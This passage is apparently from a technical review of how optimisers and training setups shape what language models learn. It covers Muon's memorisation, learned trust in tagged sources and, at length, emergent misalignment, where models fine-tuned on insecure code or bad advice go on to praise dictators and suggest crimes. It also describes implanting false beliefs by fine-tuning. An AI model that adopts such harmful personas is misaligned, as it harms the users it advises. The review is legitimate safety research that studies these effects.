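LoRA is also not clearly the best remedy. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* found that for every LoRA checkpoint, some checkpoint from ordinary fine-tuning with the matched optimiser had forgotten less and learned at least as much. Earlier work had concluded that LoRA learns less and forgets less than ordinary fine-tuning, but it compared the methods only at the learning rate at which each learned best. Lowering the learning rate of ordinary fine-tuning can also reduce both learning and forgetting.

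### Memorisation and rare facts

A developer who follows the matching rule still has to choose which optimiser to use in both phases. In the GPT-2 models, using Muon throughout was clearly better than using AdamW throughout on instruction data, slightly better on code and slightly worse on mathematics. Before fine-tuning, the Muon model had been well ahead on all three. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* suggests that a model trained with Muon memorises examples before it learns the patterns in them, which would do the most harm when a small dataset is meant to teach reasoning.

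To test this, the paper trained the same architecture on 40 million tokens of web text, divided into blocks of 1,024. It shuffled the tokens in about half the blocks, so that a model could reproduce them only by rote. The models then received 128 tokens from their training text and had to continue it exactly. The table gives the percentage of correct continuations:

| Optimiser | Normal text, 1 token | Normal text, 16 tokens | Shuffled text, 1 token | Shuffled text, 16 tokens | Training loss |
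|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 88.9 | 25.4 | 65.0 | 5.2 | 1.143 |
| AdamW | 90.1 | 29.7 | 55.8 | 2.3 | 1.440 |
| SGD | 93.4 | 40.8 | 32.9 | 0.0 | 2.310 |

Muon reproduced shuffled text best and started to memorise it earliest, which is good evidence that it memorises more readily. The evidence that it learns patterns less well is much weaker, because the normal passages also came from the training text and a model could reproduce them partly from memory. Measuring how well a model has learned patterns requires new text, and on new text the pretrained Muon model had the lower loss in all four categories.

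Other work presents the same tendency as a strength. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) compares the optimisers on a question-answering task in which some facts are much more common than others. Muon learned the common facts as well as Adam and the rare ones much better. SGD learned the rare facts poorly. Most of Muon's advantage remained when it was used only for the feed-forward layers and the parts of attention that carry content. Using it only for the parts that determine where attention goes helped little.

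The two papers agree fairly well about what Muon does, because a fact that appears only a few times has to be memorised. They disagree about whether this is useful, which depends on the later data. Neither paper directly tests whether memorisation causes Muon's weaker results on mathematics.

### The amount of pretraining matters

Li and colleagues explain Muon's lost lead differently. They tuned each optimiser's pretraining settings for the lowest loss, and Muon always reached a lower loss than AdamW. After fine-tuning on mathematics, a 60-million-parameter model pretrained with Muon on 2.4 billion tokens had a better trade-off between learning and forgetting than the AdamW model. With more pretraining text, the AdamW model learned the mathematics better and forgot less than the Muon model.

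The amount of text at which AdamW overtook Muon fell as the models grew. On the same mathematics data, it was 320 tokens per weight for a model of 30 million weights and 10 for one of 600 million. The ranking of the two optimisers also reversed when Li and colleagues chose the pretraining settings that gave the best results after fine-tuning. The GPT-2 models had trained on about 65 tokens per weight, which may have been near the point where AdamW overtakes Muon. If so, their mixed results could be explained without memorisation.

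This is some of the best evidence that the choice of pretraining optimiser affects later learning. The AdamW models had a higher pretraining loss, so better pretraining can't explain why they ended up ahead. A mismatch between the pretraining and fine-tuning optimisers can't explain it either, because Li and colleagues fine-tuned the Muon models with both Muon and AdamW.

They trace the reversal to the scores a model gives to possible next tokens. For each prediction, they take the score of the correct token, subtract the average score of the wrong ones, and divide by the standard deviation of the wrong scores. If the correct token scores 10 and three wrong ones score 4, 2 and 0, this ratio is 4.9. If the wrong ones score 3, 2 and 1, the ratio is 9.8, and small random changes to the scores are less likely to give a wrong token the highest score. In the language models, the typical ratio was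 higher with Muon after little pretraining and higher with AdamW after a lot.

They also analysed a single matrix that stores random facts. After one step from zero, the ratio for gradient descent divided by the ratio for Muon is approximately

$$\frac{3\pi}{8}\Big(1 - \frac{0.9}{\gamma}\Big)$$

where $\gamma$ is the number of facts per dimension of the matrix. By this formula, gradient descent overtakes Muon at about six facts per dimension, and its advantage never exceeds 18%. Simulations of 10,000 steps showed the same trend.

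The analysis concerns gradient descent rather than AdamW, so it does not directly cover the language models. The ratio also does not depend on the overall size of the scores. Doubling every score leaves the ratio unchanged, even though a disturbance would then have to be twice as large to change the model's answer.

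## Fine-tuning experiments in which a model learns which sources to trust

The choice of optimiser, its settings and the length of pretraining can all change how much a language model learns and forgets overall. Earlier training can also make the model learn more from some of the later data than from the rest. Krasheninnikov and colleagues reported this effect, called implicit meta-learning, in 2024 and proposed the implicit bias of SGD as one possible cause. There is fairly good evidence for the effect but only weak evidence that this bias causes it.

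The motivating example is a model trained on text that includes a Wikipedia page defining "bgn" as Charles Darwin and a post on 4chan, an anonymous message board, defining "qwe" as Marie Curie. If the rest of the text agrees with Wikipedia more often than with 4chan, the model may answer questions as though bgn were Darwin, but not as though qwe were Curie.

### Two stages of fine-tuning

A model has already learned something about Wikipedia, so Krasheninnikov and colleagues replaced the sources with two tags, each a random string of six characters. Each definition consists of a tag, an invented alias and the name of a famous person. For example, the reliable tag might be "kfbxqa" and the unreliable one "wzjtoe".

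In stage 1, the open language model Pythia-2.8B trains on definitions such as "kfbxqa xyz Cleopatra" and "wzjtoe abc Socrates", and on questions and answers about the aliases, such as xyz and abc. The answers about xyz are true of Cleopatra (for example, xyz was a queen), but the answers about abc are false of Socrates (for example, abc lived in the UK). The definitions and questions are all separate training examples, so a definition can help the model predict an answer only if the model has already stored it in its weights.

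In stage 2, the model trains only on definitions of new aliases, such as "kfbxqa bgn Darwin" and "wzjtoe qwe Curie". This stage has no questions, so treating the tags differently doesn't lower the training loss. Krasheninnikov and colleagues then ask the model what qwe did. A model that has absorbed the definition answers "scientist", while one that hasn't may answer "king".

They used 4,000 famous people and six questions about each: gender, dates of birth and death, region, occupation and nationality. They replaced exact dates with decades or centuries, because an exact birth date could identify a person without any definition. The people were divided as follows:

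| Group | People | Training text |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 1, reliable tag | 1,000 | Definitions and questions that agree with them |
| Stage 1, unreliable tag | 1,000 | Definitions and questions that contradict them |
| Stage 1, no definition | 400 | Questions about an alias |
| Stage 1, no alias | 400 | Questions using the real name |
| Stage 2, reliable tag | 320 | Definitions only |
| Stage 2, unreliable tag | 320 | Definitions only |
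| Stage 2, new tag | 320 | Definitions only |
| Held out | 240 | None |

Stage 1 trained the model on five of the six questions about each person and kept the sixth for testing. With batches of 256, the 20 passes through the stage 1 data took about 1,250 updates, and the ten passes through the stage 2 data took only 40. Krasheninnikov and colleagues repeated the experiment 20 times with new tags, new aliases and a new division of the people, so the peculiarities of one random string can't explain the average result.

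### What the model absorbed

After stage 1, the model answered held-out questions best when the alias had a reliable definition and worse when it had none. It did slightly worse still when the definition contradicted the questions, so the model had absorbed even the unreliable definitions to some extent.

After stage 2, the model correctly answered more questions about new aliases with the reliable tag than about those with the unreliable tag. The difference was small but statistically significant. It was larger when the questions asked for the person directly ("What is the name of bgn?"), although the model got fewer of these right overall.

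The training losses on the two kinds of definition were almost identical in both stages. The model had memorised both kinds equally well, and the tags affected only how much it used the definitions in its answers.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues also varied how well the tags predicted reliability. When half the definitions with each tag agreed with the questions, the model ignored the tags and absorbed the definitions that the questions supported. As the tags became more informative, their influence grew. When they were right for 95% of people, the tag outweighed the evidence. The model absorbed definitions that had the reliable tag but contradicted the questions more than definitions that had the unreliable tag but agreed with them. (Krasheninnikov and colleagues compare this with a 2024 result by Allen-Zhu and Li, who put a fixed string in front of useful documents and found that the model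 then answered questions about them better.)

When asked for the name, the model did better on aliases with the third tag in stage 2 than on those with the reliable tag. This is odd because the model had never seen the third tag before, so one would expect it to absorb these definitions less than the reliable ones and more than the unreliable ones. Krasheninnikov and colleagues are unsure why this happened. In another experiment they trained on the data from both stages together, and the model then did better on aliases with the reliable tag than on those with the new one.

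Stage 1 clearly made the model treat the two old tags differently. But on questions about names, it may have made the model absorb less from both, especially the unreliable one, rather than teaching it to trust the reliable one.

### Other models and data

Among Pythia models, the effect first became noticeable at 1 billion weights and was stronger in larger models. It also appeared in the larger GPT-Neo models, in Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, and on a second dataset of questions about films, books and other creative works. The result for T5-3B, which reads its input with one network and writes its output with another, is doubtful. The paper's main text describes it as a replication, but in the detailed results accuracy falls during training in one version of the experiment, and there seems to be no effect in another.

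The size threshold probably depends on how much the models know about famous people. To remove the need for that knowledge, Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained a 70-million-parameter Pythia model from scratch on a simpler task. Each alias stood for a number from 0 to 99, and each question asked whether that number was in a list of eight numbers. The effect was weak but statistically clear over 50 runs.

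In the same experiment, the effect depended on how many questions there were per alias. With more than 12, the model could reach 99% accuracy on new questions, but definitions with either tag made no difference in either stage, because the questions alone were enough to work out the number.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues also ran an image version, in which each alias was a 3 × 3 grid of handwritten digits that stood for a grid of nine labels. Each definition gave all nine labels, and a pattern of black and white squares above the digits served as the tag. For each question, the model had to give the label of one highlighted digit. The model was a convolutional network with 28.6 million weights, trained on newly generated examples throughout, so training was effectively single-pass. With at least 50 aliases, it did much better on those with the reliable tag, and the gap grew as the number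 of aliases increased.

The results depended heavily on the order of words in a definition. When the person came before the alias, as in "kfbxqa Cleopatra xyz", the model did very badly on questions about names, with no difference between the tags. This fits the "reversal curse", an earlier finding that language models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". When the tag came last, as in "xyz Cleopatra kfbxqa", it had no effect on questions about names and a weaker effect on the ordinary questions.

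Pythia predicts each token from the tokens before it, so a tag at the end cannot affect the prediction of the person's name, and the gradient from that prediction is the same for both tags. The effect is weaker when the tag comes last, which suggests that much of the effect comes from the tag changing the update that links the name to the alias.

No independent group seems to have published a direct replication of the two-stage experiment. The variations cover several architectures and kinds of data, but they all come from one team and use artificial datasets. Krasheninnikov and colleagues list as a limitation that they did not test on the text that real language models train on.

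### Gradient alignment as an explanation

By the transfer formula, a small step on a definition lowers the loss on a question about its alias if the two gradients have a positive inner product. The explanation based on implicit bias has three steps:

1. SGD penalises the variance of minibatch gradients, which may push the gradients of different examples into alignment.
2. In stage 1, aligning the gradients of definitions and questions does less harm to the training loss when the definitions are reliable, so these pairs align more.
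3. The difference carries over to new aliases with the same tags, so that a step on a new definition changes the model's answers more if the tag is reliable.

After stage 1, before the model had seen any of the new aliases, Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested the third step. They computed the gradient of each new definition and the gradients of the questions about its alias. On average, these gradients had a higher cosine similarity and a higher inner product when the definition had the reliable tag.

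The explanation predicts this result, but the result is also close to a restatement of the effect. If a small SGD step on one definition helps with its questions more than a step on another does, the transfer formula implies that the inner products between its gradient and those of its questions are larger. The measurement confirms that this difference exists before stage 2 begins, but it doesn't explain why the gradients became aligned.

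Their measurements of the squared distance between gradients are harder to reconcile with the explanation. This is the measure closest to the variance that SGD penalises, and for two gradients $g_a$ and $g_b$ it is

$$\|g_a - g_b\|^2 = \|g_a\|^2 + \|g_b\|^2 - 2\,g_a\cdot g_b$$

On the stage 1 data, the distance was smaller for the reliable tag, as predicted. On the new aliases there was no difference, or possibly a difference in the opposite direction, probably because the gradients for the reliable tag were longer. For example, two gradients of length 2 with a cosine of 0.5 have an inner product of 2 and a squared distance of 4, while two of length 1 with a cosine of 0.2 have an inner product of 0.2 but a smaller squared distance, 1.6. As explained earlier, shortening gradients can lower a penalty on variance without aligning them.

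Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured alignment only between each definition and its own questions, because computing it for all pairs of examples would have taken too much memory. Stage 1 has about 16,000 training examples, which form about 128 million pairs, and only 10,000 of these consist of a definition and one of its own questions. SGD's penalty depends on all the pairs, so it puts very little pressure on these 10,000 in particular.

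The penalty also doesn't depend on whether a definition is true. Even if this explanation is right, the reliable pairs align more than the unreliable ones because of the training loss, and SGD's bias at most encourages alignment in general.

A further problem is that the theory concerns plain SGD, while most of the experiments used Adafactor and the image experiment used AdamW. Adam's bias can be the opposite of SGD's.

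### Larger batches

SGD's variance penalty weakens as batches grow, so if the explanation is right, the effect should fade too. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested this by training Pythia-2.8B to convergence on the data from both stages together, with a range of batch sizes. The difference between the tags shrank as the batches grew, and it practically disappeared at a batch size of about 16,000, nearly the whole dataset. Pythia-1B showed a similar trend, with a hint of a reversal at the smallest batch size, 32.

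But accuracy also fell for every group of aliases. A model that hasn't learned to answer questions from definitions can't show a preference for one kind of definition, so the effect may have vanished for that reason alone. In Geiping and colleagues' image experiments, better settings recovered most of the accuracy lost with full batches, but nobody has made the same correction here.

Training on both stages together adds a further difficulty, because the batch size then affects both how the model learns the tags and how it learns the new definitions. Krasheninnikov and colleagues reasonably conclude that gradient alignment is part of the mechanism, but that it is unclear whether SGD's implicit bias produces the alignment.

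The image experiment gives another reason to doubt an explanation that relies on minibatch noise. Every example in that experiment was new, and Vyas and colleagues found that this noise has little lasting effect in such training, although they did not test how it affects learning from later data.

### Selective retrieval

Perhaps the model stores both reliable and unreliable definitions but learns to use only the reliable ones. In stage 1, looking up a definition helps the model answer the training questions only if the definition is reliable. The model might therefore store definitions with different tags slightly differently, and learn to retrieve mainly the reliable ones. In stage 2, it would store new definitions in the same way as old ones with the same tag, and retrieve or ignore them accordingly.

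A toy model makes the idea concrete. Give each alias two stores, $s_A$ for definitions with the reliable tag and $s_B$ for the others. A definition trains its own store towards 1, with a loss of $\tfrac12(s_A - 1)^2$ or $\tfrac12(s_B - 1)^2$. The answer to a question, which should be 1, is

$$r_A s_A + r_B s_B$$

where the reading weights $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the same for all aliases. Suppose that stage 1 has raised $r_A$ to 0.9 and left $r_B$ at 0.1. A new alias starts with both stores at zero, and the two kinds of definition then have these effects:

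| | Reliable tag | Unreliable tag |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the definition | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Inner product with the question's gradient | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Cosine similarity with the question's gradient | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| Answer after a step of 0.1 on the definition | 0.09 | 0.01 |

The toy model reproduces the main result, the equal losses on the two kinds of definition, and the difference in gradient alignment. It needs no minibatches, because ordinary full-batch descent on the questions can also raise one reading weight and not the other. We therefore can't tell from the measured alignment whether SGD's bias or selective retrieval is responsible. As Krasheninnikov and colleagues point out, the two explanations are also compatible, since SGD's bias would explain why training favours the behaviour and selective retrieval would explain how the weights carry it out.

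To test retrieval, they used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations, while the model processed questions about aliases from stage 1. They trained one probe to detect whether an alias had a definition in the training data, and another to detect which tag the definition had. Both probes failed when the definitions used the standard word order (tag, alias, person), but succeeded when the alias came first and the tag second.

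The implicit meta-learning effect appeared with both word orders, so in the standard order the model probably does not work out an old definition's tag to decide whether to use it. In a summary of the work published in July 2024, Krasheninnikov and colleagues judged the hypothesis "wrong / incomplete as stated".

In a refined version, which is harder to rule out, the model always reads from the store where it keeps reliable definitions, without checking the tag. The toy model works this way, and its answer is a single number that doesn't record which store it came from. But reading from that store should give a useful result for some aliases and near-random noise for others, and we might expect a probe to detect this difference. The probe for whether a definition existed found nothing. This is evidence against the refined version but doesn't refute it, because linear probes can miss information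 that a model represents in a more complicated way.

### Learned tag meanings

One possible explanation is that the model learns in stage 1 that one tag means something like "is" and the other something like "is not". In stage 2, it would read that bgn is Darwin and that qwe is not Curie, and learn accordingly.

Fine-tuning can teach a model what a marker means. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many false facts, each document preceded by the relevant fact between special markers. They then put facts that the model had never trained on between the same markers. The model answered simple questions as though the fact were true, without mentioning the prompt, in 65% of cases after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000, compared with 9% for the original model. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that models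 without any special training favoured more credible sources when statements in their prompts conflicted.

In those experiments the statement was in the prompt, and the weights did not change while the model read it. Krasheninnikov and colleagues had to explain why a tag changes the effect of a weight update, and they object that knowing what the tag means does not by itself change that effect. Neither training stage has a loss term that rewards the model for absorbing a statement less when it is marked as false.

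A small test skipped stage 1 and used "is" and "is not" as the tags. The model did better with the "is" definitions on questions that asked for names, but not on questions about attributes such as the country where the person lived. Stage 1 with the random tags had produced a difference on both kinds of question, so knowing the ordinary meaning of negation was not enough to reproduce the whole effect.

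Later work suggests that this gap between understanding and learning is quite general. In *Negation Neglect* (2026), Mayne, McKinney and colleagues found that fine-tuning language models on documents that flag a claim as false makes them believe the claim. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), models easily recognised such a warning when asked whether a document was trustworthy. But adding clear warnings to the training documents weakened the implanted beliefs only when the claims were egregiously false.

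These results may be compatible because stage 1, besides teaching the model what the tag means, trains it on thousands of questions whose answers depend on which definitions it uses. This training may create a link between the tag and the update that an ordinary warning lacks. *Believe It or Not* offers some evidence that such a link is possible. When the researchers told the model to pretend the false documents were true, training on them no longer implanted the belief.

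### Out-of-context abduction

Abduction means inferring the hypothesis that best explains some observations. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) investigated whether a language model can do this with facts from its earlier training instead of its prompt. They invented three chatbots: Pangolin answers in German, Albatross gives the wrong answer to yes-or-no questions, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on descriptions of the chatbots, without any examples of their replies.

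In the first test, the prompt contained example replies and asked the model its name. After one or more German replies, GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84% of the time, up from 49% without examples. GPT-4o did not succeed with the other two chatbots, and GPT-4o mini did not succeed with any of the three.

Their second test resembles implicit meta-learning more closely, because it measures learning from later data. They fine-tuned GPT-4o in seven rounds on replies with more and more words that begin with vowels. The model that had trained on the descriptions averaged about 50% such words after four rounds, while the model without that training took all seven to reach that level. GPT-4o mini again showed no significant difference.

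Earlier text can therefore change how quickly a model learns a behaviour, but this evidence comes from one behaviour and one model. The comparison model had not been fine-tuned on unrelated questions and answers, so the extra training may have contributed to the faster learning. After the second round, GPT-4o also called itself Axolotl less and less often (apart from a brief rise in the fifth), although its replies became more like Axolotl's. If inferring the right name had caused the faster learning, one might expect the model to use that name more often as its replies became more like Axolotl's.

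Imran and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that abduction could also explain implicit meta-learning. The hypothesis would be that a source is reliable, the facts would be its statements, and the observations would be the answers in the training questions. This reasonably describes stage 1, where the answers are evidence about the tags, but it does not fully explain stage 2. Even if a model has inferred that a tag is unreliable, some mechanism must still make an update on a new definition with that tag less effective.

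Implicit meta-learning also appeared in a very small image network, with 28.6 million weights. Imran and colleagues conjecture that abduction emerges only in sufficiently capable language models, which would explain why GPT-4o mini failed. Given the image network's result, either implicit meta-learning does not need abduction, or "abduction" means something much simpler than reasoning from known facts.

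### Training for the ability directly

Krasheninnikov and colleagues compare their result to MAML, which also produces weights that make later updates more useful. MAML trains for this directly, while stage 1 only reduces the loss at the current weights.

The MAML-like training of Zhang and colleagues did reward learning from a passage in one gradient step. In one version the target was the model's own behaviour when prompted, with no correct answers needed. If $c$ is the passage, $q$ a question about it and $P_0$ the original model, the objective is to minimise

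$$D\Big(P_0(\cdot\mid c, q)\ \Big\|\ P_{\theta - \eta\nabla L(c,\theta)}(\cdot\mid q)\Big) + \lambda L_{\text{LM}}(\theta)$$

where $D$ measures the difference between two sets of predicted probabilities, and the second term preserves general language ability. The results were almost as good as when the training used correct answers.

Using LoRA for both the meta-training and the later gradient step raised accuracy on questions about short passages from 58.6% to 72.0%. Fine-tuning on an irrelevant passage made the answers worse, which suggests the model was using the passage's content.

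The ability was narrow, though. Meta-training on Wikipedia text raised accuracy on the passage questions only from 47.3% to 47.8% or 48.0%, depending on whether it came before or during ordinary training on those questions. A model meta-trained for one passage at a time scored 39.6% when it had to learn 16, lower than the 42.6% scored by a model without meta-training. Meta-training with 16 passages at once raised the score to 46.6%.

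Stage 2 of the implicit experiment involved about 40 updates on 960 definitions, and the difference between the tags persisted. The two results are hard to compare because Zhang and colleagues measured how much a model learned from any passage, without marking some as more reliable than others. But if an ability trained with an explicit objective depends so much on the type of text and the number of updates, one learned implicitly may not carry over from random tags to websites, authors or writing styles.

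### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The batch-size experiment would be much more informative if only stage 1 varied. An experimenter could run stage 1 with plain SGD at several batch sizes, including the full dataset, and tune each run until all the models answered held-out questions about the old aliases equally well. Stage 2 would be identical for every model. If the full-batch model still absorbed more from the reliable tag, minibatch noise would not be necessary for the effect. If it didn't, the experimenter could add SGD's variance penalty to the full-batch loss, as Geiping and colleagues did with image networks, and see whether the effect returned. This is practical, since a run of the small from-scratch experiment took about three hours on one GPU.

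To test for selective retrieval, an experimenter could train the model after stage 2 on new questions about the old aliases, with answers that agree with the unreliable tag's definitions. The model would see no further definitions and no questions about aliases from stage 2. If it then began to answer correctly about qwe, the fact that qwe means Curie must already have been in its weights, unused. If it learned to use the old unreliable definitions but still failed on qwe, the difference more likely arose during the stage 2 update.

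To test the learned-meanings and abduction explanations, an experimenter could question the model after stage 1, either by putting a new definition with the unreliable tag in the prompt or by asking whether statements with that tag are usually true. If the model showed no sign of knowing that the tag is unreliable, yet still learned less from statements with that tag in stage 2, this would count against both explanations. Krasheninnikov and colleagues have also asked whether implicit meta-learning occurs in random forests, which combine many decision trees and normally use no gradient descent. If it does, at least some forms of the effect come from the data and do not depend on SGD.

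## Explaining how language models generalise from narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can change a model's answers on subjects that the new data never mention. The best-known case is emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, gives harmful answers in unrelated conversations. Many different changes to the weights would fit those examples, and implicit bias is one possible reason why ordinary training often reaches one with very broad effects.

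### The original experiment and its replications

Betley and colleagues reported the effect in 2025, after fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that had a security flaw. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code, as Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. When the requests presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, the broad effect largely disappeared.

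The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. Betley and colleagues counted 20% of answers as misaligned on eight questions, but 6% on a set of 48 that they had registered in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that Betley and colleagues chose the eight questions after the fact because the answers to them showed interesting behaviour.

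*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reproduced the result and extended it to bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and five other subjects. Training on correct advice about the same subjects had no such effect. After training on bad advice about cars, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. A version of GPT-4o without safety training became misaligned to a similar degree, so the effect is not just a loss of safety training.

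The effect is less reliable in other models. Schreiber and Goldstein trained twelve open models, the largest with 671 billion weights, on insecure code and on secure code, and compared how each version completed 240 unfinished sentences. GPT-4o again became misaligned, but only two of the twelve open models did so in both runs, and those two models each had more than 200 billion weights.

That threshold may apply only to insecure code. Bad advice can misalign much smaller models, including the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that Nadaf studied. After training on insecure code, this model gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time. After training on the educational version, the rate was 4.5% to 8.0%, so the control that had defined the effect in GPT-4o failed in this model.

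*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compared eight open models and found that the two newest, Gemma 4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, were the least susceptible, although newer models were not consistently safer. Two of the eight lost about six percentage points of general capability during fine-tuning, and such a loss can lower a model's score without making it more malicious.

### Why a general solution might be easier to reach

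Soligo, Turner and colleagues proposed an explanation based on implicit bias. The training examples allow both a general solution, in which the model gives harmful answers on every subject, and a narrow one, in which it does so only on the subject of the fine-tuning data. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that Soligo and colleagues used measures of efficiency and stability to show that the general solution is much easier to reach. An efficient solution fits the data with a small change to the weights, and a stable one still fits when the weights are slightly disturbed.

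The two-weight model shows how a general solution can be more efficient. Suppose the output measures how harmful an answer is, and the weights are changes from the original model. The first weight's input is 1 on medical questions and 0 on all others. The second weight's input is 2 on every question. Training on bad medical advice is then the familiar example, with input (1, 2) and target 5.

The narrow solution is (5, 0), with a length of 5. Gradient descent from zero reaches (1, 2), with a length of 2.24. On an unrelated question with input (0, 2), the narrow solution outputs 0. The gradient-descent solution outputs 4, so most of its harmful behaviour has spread to other subjects.

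How far it spreads depends on the optimiser, but also on how strong the general signal was before fine-tuning. The table gives the output on an unrelated question:

| Solution | General signal of 2 | General signal of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 4 | 1 |
| Sign descent | 3.33 | 1.67 |
| Narrow | 0 | 0 |

The strength of the signal matters more here than the choice between the two optimisers. That strength comes from earlier training, so even this explanation relies on what pretraining has put into the model. (The example says nothing about stability, because the loss of a linear model has the same curvature at every solution.)

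Reaching the narrow solution requires an extra constraint. In the two-weight model, adding one unrelated question with a target of 0 leaves (5, 0) as the only solution. For language models, Soligo and colleagues used KL regularisation. KL divergence measures how far one set of predicted probabilities is from another, and penalising it helps keep the fine-tuned model's answers close to the original model's.

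Such a penalty can also serve as a defence, but in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025), it interfered with learning an artificial arithmetic task, apparently because the task required behaviour far from the original model's. Mixing safety examples into the training data avoided that problem, but larger shares of them tended to make the answers less coherent. Both defences change the objective or the data, so they are explicit preferences rather than implicit ones.

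Nadaf's measurements of curvature fit the idea of efficiency. Fine-tuning on bad advice moved the Qwen model along weight directions whose total curvature was about seven times that of randomly chosen directions. Curvature is also higher along the general weight in the two-weight model, where it is four times that along the narrow weight because the general weight's signal is twice as strong. A small movement in a high-curvature direction changes the output a lot, so gradient descent uses such directions heavily.

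### Changing how the fine-tuning runs

If implicit bias selects the general solution, training differently might reach a milder one. Zhang and colleagues tested this by varying the learning-rate schedule with the model and data fixed. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice, using learning rates that fell smoothly, fell and restarted, or repeatedly rose and fell. They then searched for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score.

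Some pairs differed by 16 or 17 points out of 100 on 24 test questions, but the largest difference on 320 questions was about 2 points, so most of the apparent advantage was noise. Misalignment largely followed the training loss, whatever the schedule. Zhang and colleagues can't tell whether their runs reached the same solution or different ones with equally broad effects.

These results suggest that changing the schedule is unlikely to help, but we can't tell from them which explanation is right. Every schedule might strongly favour the general solution, or the data and the pretrained model might allow few milder solutions. Comparing runs with different update rules at equal loss would be more informative.

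The length of training makes a clearer difference. Schreiber and Goldstein saved checkpoints during fine-tuning on insecure code and found the last one that was not significantly more misaligned than a model trained on secure code. In DeepSeek-V3.1, this was step 8 of 40, when the model had learned at least 93% of the coding task. Across the seven runs that became misaligned, the average share of the task learned by this checkpoint was also 93%. For GPT-4o, whose checkpoints they could not inspect, training at 3% of the original learning rate removed about three-quarters of the misalignment and reduced task performance only slightly.

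This timing is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the efficiency argument. In the two-weight model, both weights grow in a fixed ratio, so answers to unrelated questions get worse from the first update, in step with progress on the task. But Schreiber and Goldstein found that most of the task was learned before those answers got worse.

Nadaf's results suggest a partial answer. Nadaf measured the log-probability of a harmful answer minus that of a harmless one, instead of counting harmful answers. The gradient before fine-tuning predicted fairly well which questions would shift most, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.80, and the relation was the same at step 20 as at step 375. The probabilities could therefore shift for some time before harmful answers became frequent enough to detect. This may not hold for the much larger models that Schreiber and Goldstein studied.

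The same measurements also show that a gradient provides little information specific to emergent misalignment. Nadaf took Adam's first step, which is the same as a step of sign descent, and compared its direction with the direction that makes harmful answers more likely. The two aligned slightly better for insecure code than for the same code in an educational setting, but they aligned better still for ordinary, harmless chat. The gradient's predictions therefore partly reflect how easily any fine-tuning can change the answer to a given question.

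### A ready-made character

OpenAI's explanation is that the pretraining text contains many malicious characters, which a model has to represent to predict the text well. Fine-tuning on bad advice might then only strengthen a character the model can already imitate.

Wang and colleagues looked for such a character with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that describes a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large set. They trained one with 2.1 million features on part of GPT-4o's pretraining data. They then took the 1,000 features whose activity rose most after fine-tuning on bad advice and added each one to the original model's activity to see whether it caused misalignment.

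Ten features strongly affected misalignment. One of them, called the "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model examined. Adding it made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in fine-tuned models. This is causal evidence that the feature affects the behaviour, but it doesn't explain why training strengthens that feature instead of a narrower one.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the origin of similar features in four open models. They searched a million web documents from a pretraining collection for text connected with the features that controlled misalignment, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This supports the account, but a document can activate a feature without having created it. A stronger test would be to remove the villain stories,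 repeat the pretraining and see whether fine-tuning still had the same effect.

Nadaf tested whether the structure exists before the harmful fine-tuning. The unmodified Qwen model read the same text twice, once with the speaker described as reckless and once as careful. The differences in its internal activity were similar across four unrelated subjects. Removing these differences from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to none, while removing random directions had no effect. But the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour, so the experiment did not produce the narrow solution that Soligo and colleagues compare with the general one.

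Nadaf contrasts two accounts of why bad behaviour spreads beyond the narrow task. In the first, bad examples are evidence about what kind of author the model is imitating. In the second, the spread is a by-product of optimisation, because directions that help with the narrow task also affect other answers. Nadaf found more misalignment when the same amount of bad data covered four subjects instead of one, and takes this as support for the first account.

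The two-weight model gives the same result without any inference about authors. With four subjects, each with its own narrow weight, gradient descent produces an output of 4.7 on unrelated questions instead of 4, because the general weight learns from all four subjects while each narrow weight learns from only one. The experiment is therefore compatible with both accounts.

The persona account and the implicit-bias account also explain somewhat different things. Pretraining data can explain why a strong general feature exists, and the optimiser's bias can explain why fine-tuning uses it. Wang and colleagues found broad misalignment even when they trained the model with reinforcement learning, where it receives only a score for each of its answers, instead of on written answers. They infer that general misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it. Soligo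 and colleagues could similarly argue that general misalignment is an efficient solution because the model already represents it.

### Distance from the training data

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that the effect of fine-tuning weakens with distance from the training data, whereas a single character switched on by fine-tuning should affect most conversations. They ran 822 user prompts through each original model and measured how far its internal activity was from its average on the fine-tuning prompts. After fine-tuning, the closer prompts drew more harmful answers. Over 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning.

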